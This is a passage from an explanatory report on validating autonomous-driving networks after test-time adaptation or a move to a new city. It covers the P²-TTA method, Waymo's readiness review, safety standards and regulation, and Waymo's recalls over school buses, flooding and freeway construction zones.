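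For each new camera frame, P²-TTA takes these steps:

1. It calculates two errors. The first is the network's uncertainty about the objects it detects. The second is the squared distance between the car's present position and the position the planner predicted for it from the previous frame.
2. It changes the selected weights slightly to reduce the sum of the two errors.
3. It keeps each new weight within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values.
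4. It repeats the earlier prediction with the new weights. If the prediction is closer to the car's actual position than before, it keeps the new weights. Otherwise it restores the old ones.

The whole process averages 19.9 milliseconds per frame. It reduced L2 error and collisions in all three Singapore districts, and in most tests with fog, snow or other image faults. The researchers caution that the acceptance check in step 4 does not directly assess collision safety, and their tests on UniAD with heavy image noise support this.

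| Version of the method | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| Position error only | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Both errors, without the acceptance check | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Full method | 1.25 | 0.72 |

With position error alone, every accepted update improved the planning measure, but the collision rate did not fall. In the full method, however, removing the check eliminated the entire reduction in collisions.

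Comparing the network's predictions with the car's actual position may be less informative when the network is driving. A human drove the car in the nuScenes recordings, so a prediction close to the actual position agreed with a human's choice. A driverless car follows the network's own plan, so if the plan leads into the wrong lane, the prediction will still match the car's position and the comparison will not reveal the error.

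The closed-loop evidence is limited to ten simulated routes with noisy images. Adaptation raised the driving score of all five planners tested, but collisions fell for only three. Where the researchers had several configurations of the method, they reported the one with the highest driving score, so the results are probably better than a fresh test would show.

### Validating weights that change after the test

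A road test of an adapting network evaluates the starting weights, the update method and the sequence of scenes together. Two cars that leave the depot with identical weights may by evening respond differently to the same pedestrian if one spent the day in tunnels and the other in rain. Engineers therefore can't treat scenarios late in a drive as further tests of the starting weights.

Resetting the weights at the start of each trip means that every trip begins with the same network, so engineers can count whole trips as independent tests if the routes and conditions are varied enough. By the zero-failure formula, about 3,000 trips without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips include one. The test trips have to be as long as real ones, because harmful changes to the weights can build up during a trip.

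The nuScenes tests of P²-TTA reset the weights after each 20-second scene, so they do not show what happens over an hour. The limit in step 3 does not prevent long-term drift, because the moving average shifts with the weights. The average can shift by up to 0.001 per update, or about 0.04 over the 40 frames of a scene. At ten updates a second, it could shift by up to 36 in an hour, whereas scale values in such layers typically start near 1. A fixed limit around the tested weights would prevent this drift. For small networks or single layers, methods like that of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can calculate how much the weights can change without accuracy falling below a required level.

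Adaptation also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that uses the network's internal features may need refitting after every update. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the sequential test to a changing classifier by tracking the average risk of all versions used so far. A label-free form of the test uses the classifier's uncertainty in place of errors and resets the threshold for each version on labelled source data. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right from wrong answers, which nobody can check in operation without labels. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that adaptation can collapse without any visible sign, leaving accuracy close to zero.

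In a fleet, an average can hide one car whose weights have drifted badly, so engineers need results for each car and a log of its weights to reproduce any failure. They can avoid most of these difficulties by collecting the day's recordings, fine-tuning the network offline and testing the new version with its weights fixed before any car uses it. Cars then can't adapt to haze on the day it appears, and have to slow down or stop if it is outside their operating conditions.

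## Who decides that a system may drive in a new city?

In most of the United States, the company that builds a driverless car decides when it is safe enough for a new city. Some states require a permit. No federal agency has to approve the move in advance, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate after something goes wrong. Officials in the European Union, Britain and China have a larger part in the decision before release.

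### Denver, San Diego and Tampa

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026. Its usual route to a public launch has four stages:

1. People drive the cars by hand. In Denver, the company also mapped the roads and trained the driving system, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*.
2. The cars drive themselves with a specialist on board, who reports local peculiarities. Engineers also run the system in a virtual replica of the city to measure how well it generalises, as Waymo (2023) describes.
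3. The cars carry employees with nobody behind the wheel.
4. The company admits members of the public, a few at a time.

Waymo begins by testing zero-shot transfer, running its existing system in the new city. A company representative quoted in *Waymo to test in 10 new cities in 2025* said the aim was to see how it performs "without having to retrain or make adjustments". Engineers can update the perception system if it has trouble with local differences, such as fire engines that look slightly different in San Francisco and Austin.

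The employee stage was short. On 8 July, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that employee rides would begin soon in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. The public launch in the first three cities followed less than eight weeks later. If 50 cars in one city each drove 100 miles a day for all 55 days, they would cover 275,000 miles. Human drivers would have about one crash over that distance, at the average rate in the four urban areas compared earlier. A stage of that length can reveal common faults, but it is too short to measure the rate of serious crashes.

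Denver also has no snow in July and August, so the employee rides could not test driverless operation in snow. In some cases, the vehicle was new as well as the city. According to Infobae's *Waymo lanza sus robotaxis sin conductor en Denver, San Diego y Tampa* (2026), some riders in Denver and San Diego travel in a new vehicle built on a platform from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, while Tampa has models that Waymo already used elsewhere.

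Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) reports that the company spent months validating its system on local streets, but gives no results from that validation. It cites 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, a figure that comes from cities where Waymo already operated.

### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo applies the same review to major software updates, new areas and new vehicles, as it explains in *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) details the review's twelve criteria, five of which depend heavily on where the car will drive.

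| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of how a driver should respond |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with an adjusted human rate |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, compared with targets |
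| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of test scenarios, and rates of violations compared with targets |
| High-severity risks | Coverage of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |

The other seven cover system hazards, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, the severity of software bugs, risk management, and monitoring in operation.

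Engineers must identify the rules of the road that apply, turn them into testable requirements, and measure how often the system complies. In the Boston-to-Singapore example, someone should notice at this step that "keep right" no longer applies. The predicted crash rate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would have happened if, say, a safety driver had not taken over.

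Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo also uses data from earlier configurations as evidence if they "remain behaviorally relevant". As with the reuse of old miles, the value of this evidence depends on whether the change made anything worse.

Approval can come with limits. The company can leave difficult conditions such as dense fog out of the operational design domain, release new software to part of the fleet first, and cap the miles that cars may drive in each city. The expected number of crashes is

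Σ (miles allowed in city c) × (crashes per mile in city c).

Suppose engineers think the rate of serious crashes in a new city could be as high as 2 per million miles (an invented figure). A cap of 100,000 miles would then keep the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.2. The cap limits the total risk to the city while the company learns, but it doesn't make any single trip safer.

The experts who run each assessment report their results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board approves or rejects the release. All three groups are part of Waymo, as are the people who independently check the process. The three groups combine the twelve results by judgement instead of calculating a total risk. No criterion automatically takes priority over the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past.

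Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets and argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo examines before it enters a city, but not how good the results must be or whether the results for Denver met the targets.

### Developers that rely on generalisation

Wayve, a British company, develops an end-to-end driving network that it says can drive in new cities without detailed maps of them. In 2025 it reported that a network trained in Britain performed as well in America as in Britain after training on about 500 hours of American driving data. This is encouraging for a move between Boston and Singapore, where the side of the road also changes. However, a safety driver was on board and Wayve used its own measure of performance, so the result does not give a failure rate for driverless operation. Wayve, Waymo and Baidu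 are unlikely to open driverless public rides in London in 2026 because of technical or regulatory delays, according to Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*.

Tesla also relies on cameras and a neural network instead of detailed city maps. Its main published evidence is how far customers' cars drive between crashes with a human supervising. Those figures cover far more places than any robotaxi fleet has reached, but they measure the network and the human together, so a network that needed human intervention every day could still have a low crash rate. Tesla has expanded its robotaxi service place by place, from Austin to other parts of Texas, and plans to add Miami.

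Waymo makes a similar claim about generalisation in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). The company says it compares performance in each new city with a proven baseline, refines the system where needed, and finds fewer local differences each time, but it did not publish the comparisons. Another reason for this approach, given in Waymo (2022), is that an improvement made for one place can help everywhere. By the same logic, an adjustment for Denver could introduce a fault in Phoenix, so the older cities need retesting as well.

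### What a safety case must show after a change

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the car is safe in Singapore", into narrower claims that each need their own evidence, such as "the car yields to pedestrians when turning right at night".

After a change, engineers have to find every claim whose evidence depended on what changed. Tests of the brake hardware may still be valid after the network is fine-tuned for Singapore, but engineers have to repeat the tests of pedestrian detection there. The safety case also has to show that the old claims are still the right ones, since a new city can have hazards that nobody in Boston had to consider.

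Three standards bear on this, and they differ in how directly they call for evidence from the target.

- UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It requires companies to analyse the effect of each change and keep the safety case up to date. The argument must cover the whole operational design domain, so a company that adds Singapore needs evidence that applies there, but the standard does not prescribe how much of it must come from local roads.
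- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works perfectly and the software misreads the scene. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, and then validate the system in situations representative of its intended use, including ones they did not foresee. For a new city, that is hard to do without local data.
- ISO/PAS 8800 applies to machine learning in road vehicles. It asks developers to show that their training and test data represent the conditions in which the network will operate. This is the closest of the three to a direct demand for target data, and it covers retraining too.

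None of them sets a minimum number of local miles or a maximum failure rate. ISO 21448 requires a company to define what risk it will accept, and *Risk Management Core* (2023) includes the same requirement in its framework for automated driving. A company could therefore follow the process and still set a weak target, unless a regulator or an independent assessor challenges it.

### What regulators require

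The law determines whether anyone outside the company must agree before the cars arrive.

| Rules | For a new area | For a software update |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Does not deal with location | The manufacturer checks whether the update affects the vehicle's approval and, if so, seeks an extension |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The approved operational design domain must cover the conditions there; national and local authorities can still restrict services | The manufacturer needs an extended or new approval if the update affects what the authority approved |
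| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself | The responsible company must ensure that the car still drives safely and legally |
| US federal rules | No advance approval | No advance approval; NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles approves the operational design domain | A new approval if the update extends that domain |
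| China | Pilot projects run in designated areas | The industry ministry must approve remote updates that change automated driving functions at level 3 or above |

At level 3 and above, the system does the driving while it is switched on. The UN forum behind Regulation No. 156 has also developed a global regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management. Britain is bringing its Act into force in stages.

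European type approval usually covers a type of vehicle rather than a city. An approval for roads with certain speeds, weather and markings might extend to several countries, so what it covers depends heavily on how precisely the manufacturer describes the operational design domain. For example, "urban roads in daylight" would include streets where traffic keeps left as well as those where it keeps right.

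California has a further step for passenger services. After the Department of Motor Vehicles approves a larger area, the company files the approval and a map with the state's Public Utilities Commission. For one such expansion, Waymo filed a map and an approval letter dated 21 November 2025. For an earlier one, it also revised its passenger safety plan. These steps check whether the company has permission and a plan for each area, but they don't measure the failure rate there.

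Rules vary widely in other states. New York law prevents Waymo from operating without a driver, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo has sought "legal clarity" in Washington, Minnesota and Illinois, according to Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout* (2025). Several Minneapolis City Council members have shown interest in requiring a human driver in every car.

### Stopped school buses

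In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because they sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The driving system already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the system sometimes wrongly classed a waiting car as an obstruction, and the car moved off while children might still have been crossing. This is a negative flip, as described earlier, because the update made the system fail in situations it had previously handled. The filing does not mention fine-tuning or adaptation to a new city.

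Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, a few days after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported "successful validation" of the correction but did not describe the tests. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The November correction did not end the violations. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle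 Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The correction concerned the software's priorities and could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer, so a test of the whole service has to include the remote staff.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already covered much more than the faulty release. NHTSA told Waymo to provide the operational design domain in each area, say whether its approach to school buses varied by location, and list every relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

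On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that every car had the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

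That reply is some evidence of improvement, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it. A count of encounters would be stronger evidence. If Waymo's cars had encountered 3,000 stopped buses under varied conditions without a violation, the zero-failure formula would put the violation rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

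### Flooded roads

The flooding incidents are more closely connected to local conditions. Waymo opened its service to the public in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. On 20 April, during heavy rain, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Floodwater from a creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water there on 4 April.

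On 20 April the system detected the water but responded wrongly, so a test that scored only whether it recognised water would have missed the fault. The recall covered 3,791 cars and both generations of the driving system in use, with production dates going back to March 2022. Years of driving elsewhere had not led to a recall for this fault.

Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the accident. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy as weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The company was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report in May. In effect, Waymo had reduced the operational design domain until it could correct the system.

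Such a restriction works only if the company can predict where floods will occur. Later in May, several cars had trouble in a storm in Atlanta. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one passenger's car got stuck in water three times and that customer service staff had to reverse it out twice. Waymo suspended its service in the city and said the flooding had begun before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory.

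A car that stops for every patch of water can block traffic. Earlier that month, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane beside water on the road while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Engineers checking a remedy have to count unnecessary stops as well as cars that enter deep water.

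### Closed freeways

Faults can also appear in a city the company knows well. Waymo offered its first fully driverless service in Phoenix and later extended its operations to freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them.

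On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the system sometimes failing to recognise the construction zone and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Seven cars made much the same mistake on one day, which shows how far failures in a fleet can depend on one another. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may not, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the error until someone closes the route to them or changes the software.

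The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Here too, the filing describes the changes in some detail but gives no test results.

### Learning on public roads

Developers argue that they can't discover every local hazard in advance, so a careful release has to include learning on the road. Waymo (2023) described how driving in large cities had helped the company handle heavier fog, hand-held signs and construction zones with missing signs. It adds what it learns in one city to the software for all of them. If the cars already crash less often than people, a delay also means more crashes, because human drivers make those trips in the meantime. The company limits the harm from an unexpected fault by starting with a few cars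 and with employees as passengers.

Critics reply that people outside the car never agreed to take part. GovTech reports that the Austin school district said of Waymo's attempts to correct its software, "We cannot allow Waymo to continue endangering our students." Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could ensure that they would obey the law. In the same report, Waymo's chief safety officer cited a rate of injury crashes with pedestrians 12 times lower than human drivers'.

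Both claims can be true, because a system can have a low average crash rate and still perform poorly beside school buses. Employee rides don't address the district's complaint, since the car poses the same risk to a child crossing the road whoever is riding in it.

The district's request was also narrow. Waymo had good reason to limit its cars after the floods and the freeway incidents, and it did so within a day in San Antonio and the Bay Area. But the Austin incident in January happened during the morning school run, about two months after the company finished installing its correction. Before driverless cars returned, cars with a safety driver could have kept encountering school buses at those hours, which would have provided the evidence that the correction worked.
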